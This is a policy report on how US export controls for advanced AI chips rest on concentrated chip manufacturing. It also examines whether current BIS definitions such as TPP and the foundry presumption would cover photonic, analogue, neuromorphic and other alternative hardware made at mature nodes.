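# Preparing AI chip controls for an unlikely change in computing hardware

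## Why AI oversight depends on a few chip factories

Fab-centred controls are rules that governments use to influence AI by restricting advanced chips, the factories ("fabs") that make them and the machines those factories need. The United States has built up such rules since October 2022, mainly to limit what Chinese companies can do with AI. The rules give governments influence because leading AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies can produce.

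All of this assumes that AI will keep running on the present kind of hardware. If another kind, such as chips that calculate with light, could do the same work and be made in older, more widespread factories, much of the leverage would disappear. Most observers think this is unlikely, but it would matter a great deal, and governments would have to do some of the preparation years in advance.

### How AI chips are made

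Compute is the computing power used to train AI systems and to run them, which is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training compute for notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold over thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips and linking them into larger clusters.

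Almost all of these chips use digital CMOS, short for complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor. CMOS circuits pair microscopic silicon switches, called transistors, so that when one conducts, the other blocks. As a result, the circuit draws little current except when it switches. Digital circuits work only with zeros and ones, while analogue chips compute with continuously varying voltages or currents. Photonic computing does part of the calculation with light.

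Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number once matched the size of real features on the chip, but now it is only a label. Sastry and colleagues count 7 nanometres and below as high-end. Factories in many countries, including China, can make chips at mature nodes, which are 28 nanometres and above. These chips are used in cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

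Progress from one node to the next has depended heavily on lithography, the use of light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths, so the older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, has been followed by extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay by Barath Harithas for the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2022 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines, which most experts had thought out of reach. SMIC did this by splitting each complex pattern into several simpler exposures, a significantly less efficient process.

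Many companies that design AI chips own no factory. Nvidia, the largest, pays a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had about 90 per cent of the foundry market at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common AI chips, in figures from 2021 to 2023. A few hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large data centres, own most of the sites outside China that can train large models.

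### Four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to AI.

The first is detectability. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building. Satellite images can reveal the building, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are doing AI work. Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. Quantifiability means that an inspector can count chips and measure their speed, memory and the capacity of the links between them. Supply chain concentration means that very few firms control the critical steps of production. Some steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company,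 whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Supply chain concentration is the only one of the four properties that directly describes manufacturing. Sastry and colleagues describe it as strengthening the other three, while *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a shorter version of the argument, mentions only detectability and excludability. The link to excludability matters most for export controls. A data-centre owner can always deny access to its own chips, but a government can keep chips from a foreign country only if every capable seller complies, which is feasible with one dominant foundry but nearly impossible with fifty.

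A change of hardware would therefore weaken the four properties unequally. A photonic processor is a physical object, like a graphics processor, so its owner could still exclude other users. Detectability depends on size and power consumption, so hardware that did the same work on a tenth of the electricity would be harder to detect wherever it was made. Quantifiability depends on a common unit of measurement, which works well for digital chips but poorly for some analogue hardware. If production spread to mature nodes, the main loss would be the power to refuse compute to another country, because that power depends on the factories.

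Sastry and colleagues warn that the state of the supply chain is an empirical matter that "could change over time". They also expect progress in hardware and software to erode many compute-based controls, because each year a developer can reach a given level of AI performance with fewer operations, and each operation costs less. But they argue that as long as more compute keeps producing better systems, the most capable ones will still come from the few organisations with the largest clusters. This argument holds for gradual improvement, where everyone's chips get better and the same companies go on making the best ones. It is much weaker for displacement, where another kind of hardware takes over a large share of AI computing from digital CMOS, because different companies might then be able to make the best hardware.

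Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so regulators can restrict them and leave nearly all other chips alone. If serious AI work could run on parts from ordinary mature-node factories, regulators would find it far harder to keep the restrictions this narrow.

### The US rules in December 2026

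The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, acts at four layers of this supply chain.

- Chips: exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries, although a rule of January 2026 lets BIS consider chips of the Nvidia H200 class for China case by case instead of presuming refusal, as AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported.
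- Chipmaking machines: the United States already restricts exports of advanced equipment to China, and the MATCH Act, a bill still before Congress in early December, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines there, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and would give allied governments 150 days to adopt US standards, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.
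- Foundries: a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer without approved or authorised status is a controlled data-centre chip, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows the ways to overcome that presumption.
- Data centres: the same November rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that controlled chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies computing power above a set threshold to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

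The first layer determines what the last two cover. The foundry presumption covers only advanced logic chips, and the data-centre licence applies only to chips and related equipment already on the control list. BIS (2026) described the November rule as aligning remote access with existing controls on physical shipment. The data-centre licence would therefore not apply to a new kind of processor outside the chip category, however powerful it was.

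The US government also uses only part of this leverage. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the shipment of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. Far fewer seem to have arrived, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the H200 to China. Still, because the government licenses sales on this scale, it would lose less if other hardware displaced these chips than it would if it refused all sales.

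### Three ways new hardware could arrive

In full displacement, another kind of hardware takes over most training and most inference. The restrictions on TSMC's customers and ASML's machines would still limit access to a product, but AI developers would no longer need it.

New hardware could also displace current chips for only some workloads, more likely inference than training. Neuromorphic chips, for example, which imitate the structure of the brain, are useful mainly for running models that already exist. This would still be a significant change, since Nvidia has estimated that inference makes up 80 to 90 per cent of the machine-learning workload, and Amazon's cloud business has put it at 90 per cent. Governments would keep their control over the training of the largest models but lose much of their control over how widely a country could use them.

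The third possibility is that new parts complement digital chips. An optical interconnect carries data between chips as light but does no computing, so a cluster that uses it needs advanced processors as much as before. Such parts can still weaken controls slightly, because a country without access to the best chips has a strong reason to combine larger numbers of weaker ones, and faster links make that easier. News of a "photonic breakthrough" may concern either a processor or a link, which have quite different consequences for policy.

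In each case, the place of manufacture matters as much as the design. If only TSMC could make a radically new processor, using ASML's machines, controls centred on chip factories would still largely work once BIS had rewritten its definitions. Sastry and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to need the existing silicon supply chain at least in the short term. The controls would lose their effect only if the new hardware were competitive and factories outside that supply chain could produce it in quantity.

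### Why displacement is unlikely, and why it still deserves preparation

Digital CMOS has outlasted earlier rivals. IBM worked for years on superconducting computers and ended its main project in 1983. Cray Computer Corporation built its Cray-3 from gallium arsenide instead of silicon and went bankrupt in 1995. In the 1980s, according to CSIS, IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography machines because optical lithography seemed close to its limit at about 1,000 nanometres, but optical lithography kept improving. A new technology has to beat the chips on sale when it reaches the market. If the value for money of AI chips keeps doubling every two to two and a half years, a rival that needs eight years of development must offer nine to sixteen times the value for money of today's chips just to match its competitors. Its makers must also persuade developers to abandon software written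 for graphics processors. Sastry and colleagues consider quantum computers distant and poorly suited to training AI, and optical computing "mostly speculative". Their assessment is a footnote from February 2024 that gives no probability, so it is reasonable support for "unlikely" but not for any particular number.

Even a small probability can justify preparation if the possible loss is large and the preparation is cheap. If the chance of displacement is 5 per cent, a measure that costs $1 million is worth taking when it would prevent more than $20 million of harm in the event of displacement. Waiting for certainty is risky, because rules take time to write and a government cannot recall machines that sellers have already delivered. Rules on remote access, for example, came late. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS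 Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US controls did not bar foreign data centres from offering such access until the November rule, four years after the expansion of chip controls began. China, where several groups also work on photonic computing, has strong reasons to look for a way round the controls. CSIS expects it to invest where US controls are weak or absent, for instance in neuromorphic chips and in materials such as graphene, and thinks Washington might learn of a major advance only one to two years afterwards. CSIS also acknowledges that China may bet on the wrong technologies. All this favours steps that cost little if the new hardware never comes, such as watching for early signs, drafting definitions in advance and reviewing the control lists at least once a year, which Sastry and colleagues recommend in any case. It gives much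 weaker support for restricting older chipmaking equipment now, since equipment makers and allied countries would lose money from the first day, whether or not the new hardware arrived.

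## How the rules measure a chip, and how well the measures fit other hardware

Anyone drafting definitions for new hardware in advance has to start from the ones BIS uses now. The most important is entry 3A090 of the US control list, which covers advanced AI chips. BIS wrote the entry's performance formula for digital processors, and the rules on foundries and data centres use the formula, the entry or both.

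### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with its numerical precision. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiply-accumulate operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

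TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The formula includes the 2 because chip datasheets customarily count the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 300 trillion datasheet operations a second on 16-bit numbers therefore has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Exporters must use the chip's theoretical peak speed and, if it supports several bit lengths, the bit length that gives the highest TPP.

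The entry has two tiers, and the thresholds combine TPP with performance density, which is TPP per square millimetre of chip.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip that its maker neither designed nor markets for data centres falls outside both tiers unless its TPP is at least 4,800.

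It is unclear whether some other kinds of hardware fall under the rules at all, whatever their performance. Both tiers cover integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach the thresholds. A processor that multiplies with light or with continuously varying voltages arguably has no such unit, at least in the part that does the multiplying. The rules can also be read the other way, because the definition of TPP adds up "all processing units", without the word "digital", and a note to the entry lists in-memory processors, some of which are analogue, among the chips it covers. An exporter could ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

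The rules used to be clearer about analogue chips. The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, had a separate paragraph for analogue and multi-level computing units. It multiplied their operations per second by 8, whatever their precision, and applied the same threshold of 4,800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced paragraphs a.1 to a.4, including the analogue one, with "simplified control paragraphs", none of which is specific to analogue units. Since BIS presented the change as a simplification, the loss may have been a side effect rather than a decision that analogue chips were harmless.

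The old multiplier also settled what bit length means for a machine that does not use bits, which the present formula leaves open. Photonic computers, like analogue chips, work with a continuous range of values, as heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* explains. Their bit length could mean the number of bits in the digital numbers that enter the package, the resolution of the converters that turn those numbers into light, or the accuracy of the answers that come out. These can differ widely. Suppose an analogue chip performs 500 trillion operations a second, accepts 16-bit numbers and gives answers accurate to 6 bits. Its TPP is 8,000 by the first method, above the main threshold, and 3,000 by the last, below it. The 2022 rule would have given 4,000.

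### Performance density

The density test covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 on 814 square millimetres of silicon, which gives it a density of about 19.

In this calculation, BIS counts only the area of logic dies (a die is a single piece of silicon) made with processes that use non-planar transistors. Current in a planar transistor runs through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, while the channel in a non-planar transistor is a raised fin or another three-dimensional shape. The industry moved to non-planar designs at about the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes. Excluding planar dies makes sense for digital chips, because nobody can then lower a package's density by adding a large, cheap piece of older silicon.

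A processor made entirely on a mature node, however, has a countable area of zero, so its density (TPP divided by that area) is undefined. One reading is that a chip without a density cannot meet a density threshold, so only the TPP threshold of 4,800 applies. Another is that density rises without limit as the area shrinks, so every such chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more falls into the stricter tier. The first reading seems more natural, but the definition doesn't explicitly support either.

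This gap has mattered little for digital hardware. Nvidia's M40, a 28-nanometre data-centre processor from 2015, performed about 7 trillion 32-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 224. A planar digital chip would need about seven times that performance before its density mattered. The gap would become important only if another way of computing got far more performance out of an old process.

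### Measures based on the manufacturing process

Two further rules depend on how a factory makes a chip and disregard how fast the chip is.

One rule restricts the supply of tools and American expertise to factories that produce "advanced-node" chips. BIS defines an advanced-node logic chip as one that has non-planar transistors or is made at a node of 16/14 nanometres or less. Node names are only labels, so the definition refers to a table in a 2016 industry roadmap. A photonic or analogue chip from a 28-nanometre line is not an advanced-node chip, however well it performs, so the rule does not cover a factory that makes only such chips. BIS also lists particular machines by their technical features, and these controls apply whichever factory in China the machines go to. The lists are also based on what is needed to make fine digital patterns. For example, the main lithography entries begin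 with scanners that can print features of 45 nanometres or less.

The other rule is the foundry presumption, which BIS introduced in January 2025. It covers logic chips that have non-planar transistors or come from a 16/14-nanometre or smaller process, and it places them in 3A090.a unless the foundry or packaging company can rebut it. The 2025 version offered several ways to do so:

- An approved or authorised designer states that the chip's TPP and density fall below the thresholds. BIS's initial list of approved designers had 33 companies, from Nvidia and Apple to Boeing.
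- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds most AI chips, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
- A packaging company on a second approved list confirms the same figures.

BIS chose these criteria because it could not rely on performance. A customer can misstate what a design will do, contracts may bar the foundry from examining the design file, and even the file does not readily show the performance. A foundry always knows its own process node, and it can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the process's transistor density by the die area. An earlier warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory, had missed chips that met the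 3A090 thresholds with fewer transistors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule of November 2026, then removed some of the ways designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips could avoid the presumption. As an immediate result, TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customers obtain US licences, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). This leaves Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre processes. The presumption also threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars, as Morales (2026) points out in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

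A photonic or analogue chip from a mature node raises no presumption. The foundry has only its ordinary duty to investigate suspicious orders. The older warning sign would rarely help, because such a chip does not need to contain 50 billion transistors or high-bandwidth memory. The November rule has also given Chinese designers a stronger reason to get as much as they can from the 28- and 40-nanometre processes still open to them.

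### The data-centre threshold

The November rule applies the same measures to data centres. Its licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries applies above an aggregate of 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to 2,500 chips of 4,800 TPP each.

Morrison Foerster describes how BIS tried to stop operators from evading the threshold. Sites that share workloads over a network count as one "linked" data centre. The licence requirement also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, and those already serving them have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS will consider applications case by case, and it exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Separate provisions require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American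 companies. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that BIS had never enforced.

The data-centre licence covers only listed items, which are those in 3A090 other than memory, those in the related computer entry 4A090, and certain other products that contain such chips. Adding photonic processors to the list would not be enough, because the licence's threshold is in TPP. Inspectors would still need to agree on what bit length to assign to a computation done with light before they could tell whether a data centre was over the limit.

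### A worked example: Lightmatter's processor and the H100

Lightmatter, a US company, described its photonic processor in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (*Nature*, 2025). The processor is a useful test of the measures because it ran real neural networks and its published figures allow a rough calculation. The package holds six chips, which Lightmatter's *A new kind of computer* describes as photonic cores and control dies. The processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format called adaptive block floating point.

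If these are datasheet operations, TPP is 65.5 × 16, or 1,048. That is below 1,600, so the processor would fall outside both tiers of 3A090 even if BIS regarded it as digital.

However, it is unclear whether the published figure counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation or two. Physics World reports that the processor has four cores, each with a grid of 128 by 128 computing units, for a total of 65,536 units. If each unit completed one multiply-accumulate every billionth of a second, the processor would perform 65.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. BIS counts each of those as two operations, so TPP would be about 2,096. The published figure fits equally well with units that run at half that speed, if each multiply-accumulate is counted as two operations.

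According to Nvidia's specifications, the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, excluding the extra speed it gains by skipping zeros, which BIS does not count. Multiplying that figure by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832.

| Processor and method of counting | TPP | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Lightmatter, 16 bits, datasheet operations | 1,048 | 11,451 |
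| Lightmatter, 16 bits, multiply-accumulates counted twice | 2,096 | 5,726 |
| Lightmatter, datasheet operations times 8, as in the 2022 rule | 524 | 22,901 |

By any of these counts the photonic processor is much weaker than an H100, and its absence from the control list does the United States little harm today. But the counts differ by a factor of four, and for a more powerful successor the choice of count could determine whether the chip exceeds the main threshold. Lightmatter's team thinks the design could grow to 512 by 512 units on a single die, four times as many units as the whole package has now. At the same speed per unit, its TPP would be either 4,192, which is below the threshold, or 8,384, which is far above it.

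Under the higher reading, the density test also applies to the present processor, and its legal status could depend on the control electronics, although the photonic cores do the multiplying. The four photonic cores measure 14 by 24.96 millimetres each, or about 1,398 square millimetres together. If they come from a planar process, none of that area counts, and only the area of the control dies does. *The Bright Side of AI*, an article on the electronics site Hackster, gives the package's transistor count as 50 billion. If all of these transistors are on the control dies and are packed as tightly as in an H100, which has 80 billion, they would fill about 509 square millimetres. The density would then be 4.1, enough for the lower tier of 3A090. If they are instead packed as in Nvidia's V100, a 12-nanometre chip from 2017 with 21 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres, they would fill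 about 1,930 square millimetres, and the density would be 1.1, too low for either tier.

This design still depends on ordinary chipmaking. At the M40's density, its 50 billion transistors would need about 3,760 square millimetres, so the control dies almost certainly come from a more advanced process. If that process is at 16/14 nanometres or below, the foundry presumption applies to the dies, and they exceed the 30-billion-transistor limit. The designer would have to qualify for approved or authorised status and state the performance figures. Present rules would therefore still reach this photonic processor through its digital parts, but they would not reach a later design in this way if it could use control electronics from a mature node.

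### Ordinary processors that trip the thresholds

The formula also covers hardware that BIS probably never meant to control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that some central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in every server, had begun to cross the thresholds. Tesla's D1 and three models from the company Tachyum might need a full licence for export to China. Another 13 models, from Intel's Xeon line, appeared to qualify for a faster procedure that still involves BIS.

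BIS left CPUs out of the examples in 3A090 but named them in a separate, weaker control that it updated at the same time, which suggests that it did not intend 3A090 to cover them or did not expect them to become fast enough for some years. The CPUs exceeded the thresholds because their designers added circuits that multiply whole tables of numbers at once, which spares users from moving data to a separate AI chip. CSET knew of CPUs being used to run finished models but not to train new ones, and it expected more CPUs to exceed the thresholds each year.

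CPUs also show that TPP can be ambiguous for digital chips. Their makers rarely publish operations per second, so an exporter has to multiply the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. But CPUs have both a base speed and a higher "boost" speed, and CSET noted that BIS had not said which to use. For example, a hypothetical CPU with 64 cores that each perform 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle would have a TPP of about 2,100 at 2 billion cycles a second and about 3,150 at 3 billion. Only the second figure exceeds the 2,400 threshold, above which a chip with a density of 1.6 is controlled.

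Over-capture has commercial as well as legal consequences. In 2023 Intel earned 27 per cent of its revenue in China. CSET expected American companies to disable the relevant circuits for Chinese buyers, as Intel had once done on other processors. It also expected Chinese customers to move towards domestic CPUs for fear of losing their supply. An exemption would have a drawback too, because China could run models on CPUs and free its scarce AI chips for training.

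### When a legal measure stops tracking its target

BIS wants to keep certain governments from training and running AI models that could help with weapons, espionage or military operations. Customs officers cannot measure that, so the rules use proxies, which are quantities that officials can check and that normally rise and fall with the risk. A proxy can fail by covering harmless goods, such as television chips, or by missing dangerous ones, such as a fast processor made on a mature node. Lowering the TPP limit would not fix both problems, since it would catch more CPUs and still leave open whether a photonic core counts at all.

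Sometimes the measure fails because companies change their chips to avoid it. The October 2022 entry applied only to chips with both high performance and very fast links to other chips. Nvidia disabled some of these links and sold the modified chips in China, and by October 2023 BIS had concluded that chips outside the entry could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. BIS then rewrote the thresholds and removed link speed from them.

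Officials also sometimes choose the wrong number. BIS first defined advanced memory chips as those with an "18 nm half-pitch", a measure of the spacing between lines on the chip. In December 2024 it replaced that definition with the corresponding cell size and storage density from an industry roadmap. About six weeks later it had to relax both figures, because the roadmap described a theoretical model and real 18-nanometre products had larger cells. Memory chips are mass-produced, whereas regulators setting thresholds for photonic processors would have few commercial products to check their figures against. Thresholds can also become outdated, as the supercomputer limits of the 1990s did.

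Part of the problem with new hardware looks easy to fix. BIS could restore a paragraph for analogue and photonic units, with a fixed multiplier in place of bit length, and state what happens when the countable die area is zero. A multiplier of 8 would be crude, because it would overstate a chip that is accurate to 4 bits and understate one that works at 16, but exporters and inspectors would at least arrive at the same figure. The risk of catching unrelated products, such as the analogue circuits in radios and sensors, seems small as long as the threshold stays in the thousands.

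The process-based rules are much harder to adapt. BIS turned to node and transistor count because it could not trust customers' statements about performance, and a better performance formula would not make those statements more reliable. If a competitive AI processor came from a 28-nanometre line, the foundry would again have to rely almost entirely on what the customer said. Extending the presumption to mature nodes would cover most of the world's chips. A government would therefore need another way to verify what a chip can do, such as testing finished samples, or would have to rely more on oversight of data centres.

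BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites.

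## Which hardware could weaken the controls, and how near it is

Engineers are working on several kinds of hardware that the present rules might not cover, but as of December 2026 none could replace a data-centre graphics processor. Optical interconnects are the most commercially advanced, but they only move data between digital chips.

| Hardware | Process it needs | What it still takes from digital chips and memory | State in late 2026 |
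|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic processors | About 90 nm for the optics, 28 or 12 nm for the control chip | Memory, signal converters, most non-linear steps | Small networks, first commercial cards |
| Analogue in-memory computing | 14 to 65 nm, plus suitable memory cells | Signal converters, control logic, non-linear steps | Image networks with millions of weights |
| Neuromorphic chips | From 28 nm to nodes that use EUV | The same factories and design tools | Research systems, some low-power products |
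| Superconducting logic | A few hundred nanometres | Large memories | Laboratory circuits |
| New transistor materials | Existing production lines with added steps | Memory, packaging, design tools | Thousands of transistors per chip |
| Optical interconnects | Mature silicon lines | All of the computing | On sale, linking thousands of processors |

### Photonic processors

To run a neural network, a chip multiplies lists of inputs by large tables of stored numbers, called weights. In one common photonic design, each input sets the brightness of a beam of light, which then passes through a component that lets through a fraction equal to the weight. The brightness of the light that emerges represents the product, and a light sensor adds the products by collecting several beams. Other designs make beams reinforce or cancel one another, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*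 (Patel and Singh, 2026) calls the mainstream approach. Both kinds of design multiply the inputs by the whole table in a single pass of light.

Older factories can make the optical part, because its components cannot be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they guide. The electronics around it need more advanced manufacturing. CSIS's *Controlling Light* reports that Lightmatter made its optical circuits at 90 nanometres and the supporting electronics at 12. Liu, Hua and colleagues, who work for the Shanghai company Lightelligence, also give 12 nanometres for Lightmatter's control logic in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026). Lightelligence's own processor, PACE, has a 28-nanometre control chip. The foundry presumption therefore covers Lightmatter's control chips but would not cover a design like PACE.

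PACE multiplies by a 64-by-64 table of weights in 3 billionths of a second, with an average accuracy of 7.61 bits. It solved one class of optimisation problem about a hundred times faster than commercial graphics processors, although language models do a different kind of work. Lightmatter's processor is closer to what AI developers need. On a standard test of recognising small pictures, a network running on it kept 97.8 per cent of its accuracy in 32-bit digital arithmetic, without retraining.

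Researchers have since run language models too, on a small scale. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) describes a core of 16 by 16 weights that ran a four-layer model for sorting news articles by topic. The core is far smaller than the model's tables, so the team cut each table into tiles and processed them in turn. The model's accuracy was 0.905, compared with 0.930 on electronic hardware. In November 2026 the German company Q.ANT showed a language model running on an AMD graphics processor together with a photonic chip. The chip replaced one of the model's attention layers, which relate words in a text to one another. In its announcement, published by Photonics Online as *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the company describes the chip as a co-processor and promises commercial systems for the second half of 2027.

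Complete photonic systems are not yet more energy-efficient than electronic chips, although efficiency is supposed to be the main advantage of computing with light. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a working processor with nine inputs and three outputs, and estimates that it would perform 0.022 trillion operations per second per watt. The paper's figures are about 0.82 for Lightmatter's processor and about 5.65 for Nvidia's H200. Without the extra speed from skipping zeros, the H200 figure is about 2.8, still more than three times Lightmatter's, although Lightmatter's figure is for a 16-bit format and Nvidia's is for 8-bit numbers.

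In the small processor, converters and amplifiers use most of the energy, and the optics use very little. The best reason to expect photonics to improve is that a larger core would spread that energy over more multiplications. A core with *n* inputs and *n* outputs performs *n*² multiplications at each step, but the number of converters and amplifiers grows only with *n*, so doubling the core's width should roughly halve the conversion energy per multiplication. Larger cores also lose more light and are harder to calibrate, and nobody has settled how far this scaling can go.

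### Analogue in-memory computing

Analogue in-memory chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage to the cell, the resulting current equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The calculation happens in the memory, so the weights never have to move to a separate processor. That could save a great deal of energy. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from ordinary external memory uses 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip uses only a few.

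The main obstacle has been capacity. A chip that IBM and Micron described in November 2026 does much to overcome it. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-nanometre logic die bonded to a wafer of 3D NAND flash, the layered memory used in solid-state drives, with about 5 million weights in each square millimetre. At that density, a language model with 70 billion weights would need about 13,900 square millimetres, the area of some 17 H100 chips, compared with nearly 1,300 at the density of an earlier 14-nanometre analogue chip.

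The demonstration was much smaller. The team ran an image network with 11 million weights and did the non-linear steps in software. Accuracy fell from 96.39 to 95.96 per cent on pictures in ten categories, and from 79.8 to 76.57 per cent on a harder test with a hundred categories. The errors were about as large as those of a digital chip with 3-bit weights. Efficiency reached 4.2 trillion operations a second per watt, which is not far above an H200's, and the figure covers only the part of the chip that multiplies.

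The process-based rules would still cover this chip, since its logic die has non-planar transistors at 14 nanometres. But Narayanan and colleagues also list competing chips made on older processes. One from 2022 has 40-nanometre logic and holds 76 million weights. Another, from 2025, was made at 65 nanometres and reached 20.7 trillion operations a second per watt, but holds only 64,000 weights. The flash wafer also matters because 3D NAND gains capacity by stacking layers and relies more on etching and deposition machines than on the finest lithography. An efficient, high-capacity analogue chip with logic made on an older process looks at least as plausible as a photonic processor that could do the same work, yet it gets far less attention in the debate about controls.

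### Neuromorphic chips, superconducting logic and new materials

Neuromorphic chips pass brief pulses between artificial neurons, and a neuron with nothing to send uses little power. The largest system in Patel and Singh's review is Intel's Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and has been at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States since 2024. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model to Loihi 2, but it had only 370 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Intel makes Loihi 2 with a process that uses EUV lithography, so a shift to this kind of hardware would leave much of the present leverage in place. Some neuromorphic chips, such as BrainChip's Akida, are made with a 28-nanometre process, which doesn't need EUV, but they run on milliwatts and are meant for sensors and small devices. Patel and Singh consider neuromorphic computing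 a research direction for language models and not yet a competitive platform.

Superconducting logic replaces transistors with Josephson junctions, thin barriers between metals that conduct without resistance when extremely cold. The junctions switch very fast and use very little energy, and a factory can make them with features of a few hundred nanometres. But the circuits need refrigeration to about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and superconducting memory is far less dense than conventional memory, so a large model's weights would have to stay in conventional chips. The American start-up Snowcap Compute raised $23 million in 2025 to develop AI processors of this type, enough for prototypes but far too little for a competitive product.

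Other researchers want to keep the digital transistor but replace the silicon in it. Carbon nanotubes and sheets of molybdenum disulphide a few atoms thick could in principle make smaller transistors that leak less current. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a working 32-bit processor from molybdenum disulphide. It had 5,900 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Such a chip would still be digital, so the TPP formula would apply and BIS would have little trouble measuring it. It is harder to tell whether a better material would let a factory match a leading-edge chip using coarser patterns, because testing that would require circuits with many more transistors.

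### Optical interconnects

Electrical signals weaken quickly in copper, especially at high data rates, while light can carry more data over longer distances with less loss. An optical interconnect turns a chip's output into light, sends it through a fibre or a channel in silicon, and turns it back into an electrical signal at the other end. Optical switches can redirect the light, so operators can change which processors are connected.

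Several companies that set out to compute with light now earn their money from connecting chips with it. In a foreword introducing its photonic processor in April 2025, Lightmatter called the processor a look ahead and said the problem to solve today was connecting millions of chips. Its Passage M1000 link, announced the same year, carries 114 trillion bits a second. Google already uses mirror-based optical switches with 136 ports, and the quantum computing company PsiQuantum is developing a chip-based alternative that has eight ports so far, according to *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch* (Downing, 2026).

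Optical links affect export controls indirectly. CSIS notes that when data transfer is the bottleneck, a system with optical links could outperform one that has more advanced processors but no such links. Its example was Lightelligence's Hummingbird, which used light to connect 28-nanometre electronic chips, although the company published no figures to support its performance claims. The links cannot make a weak processor more powerful, however, and a buyer who combines many weak processors still pays for the extra chips and electricity.

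### Why partial gains are likelier than replacement

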